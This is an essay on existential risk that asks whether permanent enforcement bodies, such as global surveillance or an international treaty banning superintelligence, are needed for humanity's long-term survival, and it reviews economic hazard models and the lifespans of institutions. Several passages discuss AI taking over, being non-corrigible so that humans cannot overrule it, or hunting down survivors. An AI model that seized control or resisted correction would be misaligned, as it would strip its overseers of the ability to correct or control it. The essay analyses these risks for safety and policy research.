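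Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk that even well-coordinated people would accept by mistake | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution and research; enforcement alone does little |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from common materials | Preventive policing in every country |
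| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to cause mass destruction | A nuclear standoff in which whoever strikes first survives | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to disaster | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, with ordinary regulation in each country |

Type 1 depends on both how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years if the same five people could instead make a germ that kills billions in that year.

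Type 0 is the hardest for an enforcer to deal with. Before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project scientists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But in 1954, American scientists predicted that a new hydrogen bomb would yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. If the atmospheric calculation had contained a similar mistake, a world government relying on the same scientists could have made it too.

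### Policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. One is to stop all technological development, but that would sacrifice so much that it would itself count as an existential catastrophe. Slowing dangerous inventions while speeding up protective ones is more realistic. This can delay the danger, but it doesn't solve the problem if destruction still has the advantage over defence.

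Another way is to change people's motives. This achieves little for Type 1, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Suppose the number could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a tenfold range, and there are six such ranges, so the chance of that is about 5%. If the number needed lies between one and a thousand, there are only three ranges, and the chance is about 10%. Bostrom also gives 5% or 10% as a plausible reduction in the risk.

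The remaining two ways are extremely effective policing and strong global governance. To show what the policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software monitors the recordings and flags anything suspicious to human officers, who can send the police. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

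Policing within countries can't stop a government from starting a war, and one country that refused to police its citizens could leave everyone else exposed to a Type 1 attack. Some vulnerabilities would therefore require both domestic policing and a global body that can constrain states. That body could order states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and send its own inspectors to check, or it could keep an arsenal to deter anyone from rebuilding.

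It might be too late to start building these institutions once the danger is obvious. A surveillance system takes years to build, but within days of a laboratory publishing a result, a blogger might explain how to turn it into a weapon. Bostrom suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it unused. This argument supports a permanent capacity to enforce limits better than it supports permanent surveillance at full strength.

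### What Bostrom does and doesn't conclude

Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and global governance, but he does not recommend a global surveillance state. Other considerations might outweigh the reason, and its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, which Bostrom leaves open. The reason supports only the powers to stop acts that almost everybody condemns and to settle disputes between states that would otherwise end in devastation.

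Bostrom concedes that surveillance and world government could do severe harm. Better surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who believed that everything they said was being recorded might become timid and conventional. A world government could come to serve a harmful ideology or interest group and never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even if governments hardly used a surveillance system, a later ruler could put it to full use.

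The remedies might even make a vulnerable world more dangerous. Bostrom mentions in a note that global coordination could make effective national policing less likely, or the reverse, and that leaders with extensive surveillance powers might be more likely to make foolish decisions about risky technology.

None of this shows that the institutions must be permanent, because nobody needs to police a danger once the vulnerability behind it closes. The world stays vulnerable for ever only if no protective technology is possible and people never lose the ability to use the dangerous technology. Bostrom thinks nuclear weapons may be such a case. Permanent institutions would also be necessary if new vulnerabilities kept opening as old ones closed.

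### A single authority at the top

A world order that could enforce limits forever would be a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation.

A democratic or dictatorial world government could be a singleton, and so could a friendly superintelligent machine. But a singleton doesn't need a central government. If everyone came to accept a moral code that required them to favour others who followed it, and people could check who did, following it might be in everybody's interest. The code would then be self-enforcing. Singletons of any form can solve global coordination problems, such as preventing arms races.

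Bostrom thinks life originating on Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. One reason is the long historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organizations. Surveillance and mind control might make a singleton "perpetually stable" by preventing any challenge from within. That would meet the demand for permanence, but it would make a bad singleton very hard to remove.

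In a world of many states, people can escape a badly governed country, copy a better one or overthrow their rulers with outside help. These protections disappear under a singleton, a single authority that governs everyone, although Bostrom notes that a good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies within it. A bad singleton that lasted forever could itself be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died, because humanity would permanently lose most of its prospects.

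### Open-ended limits on superintelligence

Bostrom gives a race to build superintelligence as a possible real-world example of Type 2a. The leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to a rival willing to take more risk. Several proposals would stop the race by law, some of them permanently.

*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a US bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports bills to ban it in both the United States and Britain. But even a permanent ban lasts only until the legislature repeals it, and national law can't by itself control developers in every other country.

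The most detailed international proposal has no end date, but it serves a temporary purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI studies the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

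The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (advanced AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers to detect violations.

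Its duration clause says that the agreement "shall be of unlimited duration", which is common in treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the same wording. But Scher and colleagues intend the limits to last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting them:

- Researchers have a record, over years, of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.
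- Experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A globally monitored project is ready to develop AI with due caution.

A public statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, sets a similar condition. It calls for a ban on building superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably. Both proposals count as temporary institutions here because the ban is meant to end once a condition is met. A ban with no such condition implies that nobody should ever build superintelligence.

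In practice, the difference may be smaller, because an agreement meant to be temporary could lead to a permanent institution. Under the MIRI draft, amendments require the consensus of an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. If one thought the conditions had been met and the other didn't, the agreement could stay in force indefinitely. Even if both agreed, the last condition on the list would replace the agreement with a monitored global project, which might need supervision for as long as it ran.

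### Leaving the agreement

A country could withdraw from the MIRI agreement if extraordinary events put its supreme interests at risk. It would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, it would have to hand over or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, so it would leave without the means to build superintelligence.

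A country that left could still face what the draft calls Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence. These include sabotage by hackers and, as a last resort, military strikes. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the provisions for amendment, disputes and withdrawal as alternatives to war, since states that recognized the danger might otherwise attack anyone trying to build superintelligence.

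These rules are meant to stop the hazard from returning when one country leaves, but they may not work against a determined government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from pursuing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips. A clause of unlimited duration guarantees very little on its own. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles had one too, but the United States withdrew in 2019 and Russia abandoned its limits in 2025.

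### How strong are the premises?

People rarely unlearn dangerous knowledge, but the knowledge can outlast the danger. Bostrom points out that even if easily made nuclear weapons destroyed civilization, survivors would remember how to make them, or their descendants would rediscover how. People also still know how to build siege catapults, but cities don't need a treaty against them.

A ban on superintelligence aims to prevent people from learning something that nobody yet knows, which may be easier than making them forget it. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to ban. But if somebody discovered and published a cheap method of building superintelligence, the ban would lose much of its value.

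The most important premise, and the hardest to establish, is that the ambient hazard has a floor. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is willing to cause mass destruction and can't be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. But willing attackers put a floor under the hazard only if some of them can get the means and attack successfully. If defences improve fast enough, the hazard can keep falling even if the number of willing attackers stays the same.

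For Type 2a, the floor depends on rivalry between a few powerful states, and rivalries can end. Bostrom remarks that a dangerous nuclear standoff would be much less alarming if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. No one has shown that rivalry must last forever, though such friendships might not last either. The case for permanence could also be made without a strict floor, since it requires only that the ambient hazard fall too slowly for its total over time to stay finite.

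There is good evidence that limits on AI would have to cover almost everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce a ban elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. So voluntary restraint by a few leaders isn't enough, but enforcement may not be the only thing that can work, because a defence such as a vaccine can protect people from an attacker nobody has identified. Scher and colleagues reply that some AI-enabled weapons will probably be too cheap to use, and too hard to defend against, for defences to be enough.

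Whether the hazard returns at its old level depends on what people do while the limits are in force. If the computing power needed for a given AI capability kept dropping threefold each year during a ten-year ban on large training runs, it would fall to about 1/59,000 of its starting level. Lifting the ban would then create a greater hazard than the one it was meant to contain. If the ban instead stopped the research behind this drop while work on alignment continued, lifting it could be much safer than never having had it. The MIRI plan depends on the second outcome, so its designers must reject the fourth premise for AI, at least for a long enough ban.

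### Are strong states the greater danger?

Many people would object that states, especially powerful ones, have been the main source of such dangers so far. Only states have built nuclear weapons, and the Khmer Rouge government killed about a fifth of Cambodia's population. A world authority with a nuclear arsenal and an AI system watching everyone would control two of the technologies that people most fear. It might also fail to use its power, as many governments do when they subsidize fossil fuels instead of taxing pollution.

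A defender of enforcement can reply that states look uniquely dangerous historically because individuals have never had the means to kill millions. Cheap biological weapons could change that. Governments also built their largest arsenals out of fear of one another, and effective global governance would remove much of that fear. For superintelligence, Scher and colleagues add that power may become even more concentrated without enforcement. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control it.

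This is a good reply to the claim that enforcement must make things worse, but it doesn't address the risk of a government killing its own people en masse. A world authority would have no foreign enemies to fear, but there would also be no other country to rescue its victims. Bostrom describes a version of Type 2a in which leaders with robot workers and AI police no longer need most of their citizens, although such leaders might have less reason to kill them.

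Enforcement helps only if it removes more risk than the enforcing authority adds. Suppose it cuts the hazard everyone else poses from 1% a year to 0.1%, and the authority adds 0.3% of its own. The total falls to 0.4%, and the chance of surviving a century rises from 37% to 67%. If the authority adds 0.9%, the total stays at 1%. The objection is much stronger against universal surveillance than against inspectors who count AI chips, because inspectors with such a narrow job have less power to abuse.

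### The residual hazard must shrink too

Even if all four premises are true, a permanent institution doesn't guarantee any chance of surviving forever. Some danger gets past the inspectors, and the institution may add danger of its own. This remaining hazard also has to add up to a finite total over all time.

Suppose a permanent institution cuts the hazard from 1% a year to a constant 0.1%. Humanity then survives ten times longer on average, but ruin is still certain eventually.

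If the share of the danger that inspectors miss halves every 50 years, the residual hazard adds up to about 7.3% over all time, which leaves a 93% chance of surviving forever. But the ambient hazard may grow as more people gain access to the technology. If it grows by 2% a year, the residual hazard rises by about 0.6% a year despite the better inspections, and ruin is again certain if this continues.

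The MIRI agreement could face this problem. Scher and colleagues name secret state projects as one of the main threats to it. They want to ban research partly because compute requirements are falling. If efficiency triples each year, one unmonitored chip would be able to do the work of 16 of today's chips after about two and a half years. They also accept that world leaders might one day have to compare the risk of a secret project with the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

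The institution's own survival matters in the same way. If the hazard returns whenever enforcement lapses, a lapse that nobody reverses makes eventual ruin certain. An institution with perfect inspectors but a constant 0.2% yearly chance of closing for good has only an even chance of lasting 347 years. Declaring a treaty permanent doesn't lower the yearly chance of closure.

Permanent enforcement is therefore the only route to indefinite survival if the ambient hazard has an infinite total over time and the residual hazard, including the chance of a lasting lapse, has a finite one. Whether both can be true depends on why the residual hazard falls. If inspectors get better at finding hidden laboratories, the ambient hazard doesn't fall, and the world still needs inspectors. If cheap vaccines make engineered germs harmless, the ambient hazard falls too, and inspections may eventually become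 unnecessary.

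## Can the risk fall for good without a permanent enforcer?

The most detailed argument that the risk can fall for good comes from economists. Technology makes societies richer, and richer societies are more willing to pay for safety, so the hazard might rise for a while and then fall for good. Trammell and Aschenbrenner modeled this argument in 2024. In their model, humanity can survive indefinitely even if every advance in technology is dangerous. But a society that survives never stops regulating itself, and its rules get stricter every year.

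### The hazard function

A single number, A, stands for the level of technology, and it is also the most that society could consume. Society consumes a share x of this and gives up the rest for safety, either by spending on things like pandemic detection or by banning dangerous ways of producing goods. The yearly hazard δ is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall scale. The exponent α measures how fast the danger grows with technology. If α is 1, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard unless society responds. The exponent β measures how much protection a sacrifice buys. If β is 2, halving the share consumed cuts the hazard to a quarter.

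A society can survive without giving up its consumption only if β is larger than α. With the values above, a society that doubles its technology and halves the share it consumes keeps the same consumption and halves the hazard. If β were no larger than α, society couldn't lower the hazard even by putting all its growth into safety. It could survive only by shrinking its consumption to nothing, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as destroying civilization by other means. Their optimistic results depend on their assumption that β is larger.

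### Why wealth buys safety

Each year a planner chooses x by weighing the benefit of consuming 1% more now against the resulting increase in the hazard. The expected loss from that increase is proportional to the hazard times the value of the whole future.

As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them, and γ, the curvature of utility, measures how quickly its value falls. If γ is 1, a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to a rich society as to a poor one. If γ is 1.5, a society four times as rich gains only half as much from another 1%. In that case the value of the future levels off, so the planner halves the hazard to keep the two sides in balance.

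If γ is 1, the gain from another 1% stays the same while the value of the future grows steadily. The planner then lets the hazard fall only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep the total hazard finite. Survival is therefore possible only if γ is greater than 1. The table shows the long-run result for four values of γ, with the other numbers taken from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation.

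| γ | The hazard in the long run | Can humanity survive forever? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Settles at 0.3% a year | No |
| 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/t | No |
| 1.5 | Falls 0.4% a year, halving every 173 years | Yes |
| 2 | Falls 0.67% a year, halving every 104 years | Yes |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ to 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics. Economists infer such figures from how people save and work, which is very different from how they make decisions about extinction. Growiec and Prettner, who use the same kind of utility function in *The Economics of p(doom)*, call this uncharted territory. They add that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies may decide for everyone, and that these people seem unusually willing to take risks. A γ below 1 might describe them better.

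### Three centuries of sacrifice

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2% a year, α is 1 and β is 2. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the scale so that the hazard today is about 0.1% a year, the Stern Review's figure, and starts to fall around 2049. In the simulation, humanity today has about a 65% chance of surviving forever.

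Their equations give the following path. The last column shows what would happen if society stopped making sacrifices for safety in that year.

| Year | Share of potential output consumed | Consumption compared with 2024 | Yearly hazard | Chance of catastrophe that year without sacrifices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100% | 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 2049 | 100% | 1.6 times | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| 2149 | 29% | 3.5 times | 0.11% | 1.3% |
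| 2249 | 8% | 8 times | 0.07% | 9% |
| 2349 | 2.5% | 17 times | 0.04% | 51% |

Economists call a rise and fall like this a Kuznets curve, and have found similar curves for some kinds of pollution. The decline here is so slow that more than 90% of the remaining risk comes after the peak.

The last column matters most for the argument about institutions. The ambient hazard grows by 2% a year forever, and the actual hazard keeps falling only because policy keeps getting stricter. By 2349 people are 17 times as rich as today and give up more than 97% of what they could consume. If they relaxed the policy for a single year, they would have about an even chance of destroying themselves. So the model gives a reason to expect that people will want strict rules and be rich enough to accept them, but someone would still have to enforce them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly write that technological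 development "hastens the day when regulation is severe".

### Planners with rivals

The planner in the model acts for all of humanity. It can be quite impatient, but it never misjudges the hazard and has no rivals. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum thread about an early version of the model, Carl Shulman objected that the model leaves out the main problem. He agreed that a world that had settled its conflicts and understood the trade-offs could combine high consumption with very low risk, but argued that states that fear conquest may spend money on dangerous weapons however rich they are. The nuclear record supports Shulman, since the United States was already the richest country when it built its largest arsenal.

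Even without war, governments have weak incentives to pay for safety. In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh points out that a country that lowers extinction risk bears the whole cost while every other country shares the benefit. Future generations would benefit most, and they can't vote or pay. Leigh cites *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, in which the economist Charles Jones (2025) finds that spending 1% of GDP a year can be justified even if future generations are given no weight. In Jones's main case with that assumption, the figure is above 8%.

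Actual spending is far lower. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly 0.0001% of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the real effort because it leaves out regulatory costs and spending that also serves other purposes. Even so, the true figure would have to be thousands of times Ord's estimate to match Jones's.

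Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their results, though they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. Rivalry between great powers has been both severe and lasting. The planner in their model acts as a world government might, or as states might if they all kept a treaty, so we can't conclude from it that rival states would reach the same result without such a government or treaty.

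The timescale is another difficulty in the case of AI. Commenting on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, riceissa asked why many of the graphs cover hundreds of years when most discussions of AI risk look 20 to 100 years ahead. If AI raised growth to 20% a year, the hazard in the simulation would eventually fall by 4% a year, halving every 17 years. But the ambient hazard would grow by 20% a year, so any lapse in regulation would become far more dangerous within a few decades.

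### Is it safer to stop?

If existing technology carries a state risk, freezing all technology keeps that risk constant, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would go through the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers of the past century again. If such shocks kept happening, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

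This result can hold even if technology keeps growing. If technology grew by the same absolute amount each year, the simulated hazard would keep falling, but too slowly for survival. With these parameters, survival requires technology to grow faster than the fifth power of time.

The conclusion reverses under pure transition risk, where existing technology is safe and only new inventions are dangerous. A permanent freeze then removes the hazard completely, which makes it the safest course.

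If progress continues, the best speed depends on how much the yearly hazard rises with speed. Suppose one society makes an advance in ten years and another makes the same advance in five. If doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard, both run the same total risk. If it quadruples the hazard, the faster society runs twice the total risk. If it raises the hazard by less than double, the faster society is safer.

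The real world has both kinds of risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner changed their emphasis for this case in a December 2025 revision. The 2024 version concluded that speeding up technology across the board usually makes survival more likely. They now look for the growth rate that minimizes total risk, and conclude that it is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers risk. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the risk-minimizing rate can be finite if haste makes new experiments more dangerous, but it stays positive as long as there is any state risk.

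This is a strong argument against freezing everything, but most proposals for AI would stop some kinds of research and continue others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a pause on AI capabilities removes the risk of each new step, while the state risk from existing systems falls as safety research continues. In one example, a year of research cuts the hazard to 36% of its earlier level. If research could keep this up indefinitely, an infinite pause would carry less total risk than one year at the starting hazard. Catastrophe therefore isn't inevitable under this kind of freeze, though nobody knows whether safety research is that productive or would stay so.

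What is sped up may matter more than the overall speed. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, jumping ten years ahead in all technologies raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research without delaying any new capability. In one scenario, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two scenarios are very different and Gan's 75% is a forecasting group's judgement.

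### Jones and the decision to stop

In 2016 Jones modelled a society that divides its researchers between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* explains that growth in this model competes with safety for researchers but isn't bad in itself. Growth looks worse in the short run in Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model, because a larger economy faces a greater yearly risk. Faster growth could still be better overall in that model, because it brings forward the day when society is rich enough to put most of its effort into safety.

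Jones also describes technological progress as Russian roulette. Each advance carries the same risk however fast it comes, as in Bostrom's urn with a fixed chance of a black ball, so an endless series of advances eventually ends in catastrophe. If γ is greater than 1, Jones's planner develops technology up to a certain level and then stops, because people are by then rich enough that further gains aren't worth the risk.

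After that, the danger is over, because existing technology is safe in this model. But the decision to stop has to hold forever. A single planner can keep to it, but a world with many countries and companies would need some way to prevent anyone from developing the technology further. Jones's model therefore implies a permanent ban unless everybody loses interest in further progress.

In 2024 Jones applied similar reasoning to AI, weighing faster growth against a risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner object that he treats the arrival of very powerful AI as a one-off risk, when the harm might come much later.

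### AI that is reliably safe

Growiec and Prettner break the risk from AI into four questions. Does AI that outperforms humans at every economically valuable task arrive? If so, does it take over, meaning that it makes the most important decisions and humans can't interfere? Are its goals misaligned with human flourishing from the start? And if they aren't, is it non-corrigible, so that nobody can correct its goals when circumstances change? Writing p₁ to p₄ for the chances that the answer to each is yes, the chance of doom is

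p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four are 50%, the chance of doom is 19%. In another illustration, such AI is certain to arrive, with a 30% chance of taking over and a 30% chance of being misaligned. If aligned, it has a 50% chance of being non-corrigible. The total is about 20%, and slightly more than half of it comes from AI that was well aligned to begin with, so ensuring that AI is aligned at launch would remove less than half of the risk.

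The delayed danger could come from side effects of rapid growth that nobody foresaw, such as pollution or people losing their sense of purpose. A corrigible AI would notice the problem and spend resources to fix it, much as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner does, while an AI with locked-in goals would carry on as before and the extinction hazard would rise with consumption. The danger could also arise if the AI stops working after people have forgotten how to run the world without it.

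Growiec and Prettner assume that an AI that is both aligned and corrigible is perfect, so its hazard is zero and humanity survives indefinitely, apart from other dangers. This is the clearest escape from the hazard-rate argument in any of the economic models. But in this scenario the AI makes all the important decisions and humans can't overrule it, so it would effectively be a permanent enforcer, and a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

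Their model has another safe outcome, in which very capable AI arrives and doesn't take over. They assume this outcome carries no existential risk from AI, which seems too optimistic. People could still use such systems to design weapons, and an AI that hasn't taken over this year might do so next year. The outcome is lastingly safe only if something prevents takeover in every later year.

One hope is that each generation of AI will help make the next one safe. In Gan's models, the danger ends once AI surpasses top human experts at nearly everything, assuming that people still control it and that it can help align its successors. If each handover carries some risk, the finite-total condition applies to handovers as it does to years. Suppose the first handover has a 5% chance of failing. If each later one is half as risky as the one before, the chance that they all succeed is about 90%. If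 they all carry the same 5% risk, one will eventually fail. Safety then depends on whether AI systems get better at checking their successors faster than those successors get harder to check.

This route could work without a world government, but only if every developer takes it. One company's reliable AI doesn't stop another company from building an unreliable one. The reliable AI might help defend against the unreliable one, so the prospects for defence matter.

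### Defence and resilience

Leigh says extinction risk depends on the balance between dangerous capability and defensive capacity. For engineered diseases, defensive capacity includes wastewater monitoring, vaccine designs that scientists can quickly adapt, and tests that can detect previously unknown germs. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and tightening laboratory rules instead slow the spread of dangerous capability. These measures need enforcement, since an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

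Terrorist attacks with biological agents have killed few people so far, mainly because the attackers have lacked skill. One search that Leigh cites found 33 such attacks between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people in total. But in the same period researchers made horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments in about six months for roughly $100,000. Others altered the mousepox virus so that it killed every infected mouse and made vaccination ineffective. The mousepox result shows how an attacker might get around a particular defence, so Leigh favours broad defences over narrow ones.

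Improving defences can meet the finite-total condition even while attacks get easier. Suppose the hazard from engineered germs starts at 0.1% a year, progress in biology raises it by 3% a year, and better defences cut it by 5% a year. The hazard then falls by about 2% a year and adds up to less than 5% over all time. Building good defences once isn't enough, because the hazard would rise by 3% a year if they stopped improving.

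Leigh suggests treating resilience as a form of capital, like factories or education. Like other capital, resilience wears out, though Leigh doesn't discuss this. Stockpiled drugs expire and experienced staff retire, so somebody has to keep paying to replace them. Still, paying for defences forever is easier to accept than permanently policing everybody. A country can monitor its own wastewater without anyone else's permission, and if one country lets its defences lapse, the others keep theirs.

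Resilience can also make a disaster survivable. The existential hazard equals the yearly chance of a disaster times the chance that humanity never recovers from it. Food reserves and protected refuges make recovery more likely after many kinds of disaster, including some nobody has thought of. They are least useful against a hostile AI, which could go after the survivors.

### Settling space

A species on many planets could outlast the destruction of any one of them. Suppose each settlement has a 0.1% chance per year of being destroyed and a 0.2% chance per year of founding another, independently of the rest. The chance that a single settlement and all its descendants eventually die out is 0.1/0.2, or 50%. For ten settlements, it is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. Humanity as a whole would almost certainly survive, even though no individual settlement gets safer over time and nobody enforces anything.

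This requires room to keep expanding, and settlements must found new ones faster than disasters destroy them. If the two rates are equal, extinction is certain. More importantly, there must be no lasting danger that threatens all the settlements at once. A constant hazard from an AI or a weapon that can travel between planets would make extinction certain again, however many settlements there were.

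Thorstad's objection to the argument from space is that settlement would protect humanity well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are already small risks, but much less well against hostile AI. It would also make enforcement harder, because inspectors couldn't easily reach a distant settlement that was building something dangerous. A settlement offers no protection until it can survive without supplies from Earth, so settling space would do little to reduce the risk in the next few decades.

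### The time of perils

All these routes are reasons to believe that humanity is living through a time of perils, a dangerous period that will give way to lasting safety. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the idea famous. Thorstad argues that people have mostly asserted it without a strong defence, although much depends on it.

Thorstad calculates how much humanity would gain from removing this century's risk if the risk were the same in every later century. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity would complete four more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk would raise that to five. At 50%, the average would rise from one century to two. The gain is always one century, however high the risk. So anyone who thinks that the risk is high, and that lowering it now would have enormous value for the distant future, must expect the risk to fall.

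According to a summary of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that the risk will fall, but objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model made consumption the source of the danger. The most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself, and growing wealth may do little about those. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model withstands this criticism. In it, technology is also a source of danger, and each advance raises the hazard if society keeps consuming the same share of what it could. But a similar doubt applies to their assumption that β is larger than α. Giving up consumption lowers the risk only if people know how to turn the savings into protection faster than new technology creates danger. They may be able to do so for pandemics, where money can buy vaccines and monitoring. It's harder to judge for superintelligent AI, because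 nobody yet knows what a reliable safeguard would cost.

Even if Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right, their simulated time of perils is long. The human-made hazard would stay above 1 in 870,000 a year, the probable upper limit on natural risk, until about the year 3800. AI could greatly shorten that period by speeding up defensive research, or could end it early by causing a catastrophe.

Shulman argues that nobody should be nearly certain of constant-risk models, and that point also applies here. Suppose someone gives a 99% chance to a risk of 20% in every century, and a 1% chance to a time of perils in which the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. Removing this century's risk would add about 21 centuries to humanity's expected future, 20 of them from the unlikely time-of-perils case. This is a good answer to the claim that work on existential risk has only modest value.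 It helps much less in deciding whether a safety institution can ever close, because the example still gives a 99% chance that the danger persists.

Shulman thinks lasting safety is more likely than not, and the variety of routes to it lends this some support, since humanity doesn't have to rely on any single one. But hazards from separate sources add up, so each has to fall fast enough. Space settlement might deal with asteroids, and vaccines with engineered germs, while a constant risk of nuclear war or runaway AI remained. A route that lowers many hazards at once therefore helps more than several that each lower one. Reliable AI is the most promising because it could speed up research on all the other defences, but its failure would also do the most harm.

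## How long do institutions last, and what dangers do they add?

If wealth and better technology don't make humanity safe on their own, or take centuries to do so, an institution has to keep the risk low. But institutions also end. The chance that one ends in a given year is a hazard rate, so the survival formula applies to treaties and governments as much as to humanity. Researchers have counted enough endings to estimate this rate roughly.

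### Constitutions, international organizations and empires

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of national constitutions last more than 19 years, though people write them to last for generations. If the risk of ending is constant, it is 3.6% a year. Their earlier work, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, gave a mean of 17 years for all countries since 1789. Mean lifespans are usually above the median, so they probably treated constitutions still in force differently in the two calculations.

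Thomas Jefferson thought that the dead should not rule the living, and proposed that every constitution expire after 19 years. Many don't last that long. Constitutions last an average of about 10 years in Africa and 12.4 in Latin America, according to the University of Illinois' *Well-Constituted Constitutions* (2007), in which Ginsburg describes "a lot of infant mortality". Elkins and colleagues regard ambitious presidents and prime ministers as a principal threat, and found that wars and other crises also destabilize constitutions.

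By 2014, only 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted had reached the age of 100, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). This slightly overstates their fragility, since many of the 900 had been enacted less than a century earlier. Ginsburg and Melton think Norway's constitution has lasted two centuries mainly because it is easy to change. Rules that are easy to change could also help a body created to keep a limit in place survive for centuries, but they could let its members remove the limit.

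International organizations have lasted longer. Between 1815 and 2005, governments founded 561 of them with a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and 218 had ceased to exist by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, but that average excludes the organizations that still existed. The 24 organizations founded before 1900 are a better guide. Eleven were still operating in 2015, and since all 24 were founded at least 115 years earlier, this implies a constant closure rate of at most about 0.7% a year.

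A worldwide safety institution would have some advantages over the average organization. Bodies with global membership have outlasted regional ones, and *The Death of Major International Organizations* found only 21 deaths of major organizations since 1815, a considerably lower rate than for minor ones. But security organizations have died more often than technical ones.

The timing of these endings is more worrying. About 5% of existing organizations ended in the 1980s, or roughly 0.5% a year, compared with 29% in the 1940s, or roughly 3.4% a year. Many ended during or around major conflicts. An institution that limited AI or nuclear weapons would therefore be most likely to collapse when its members were fighting or preparing to fight, which is also when they would most want what it restricts.

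Empires last the longest of the three. Samuel Arbesman studied 41 ancient empires and found a mean lifespan of 220 years, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. The lifespans roughly fit a constant hazard, meaning that an empire's chance of ending in a given year doesn't depend on its age. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) found the same pattern among 168 empires, with a mean lifespan of 298 years.

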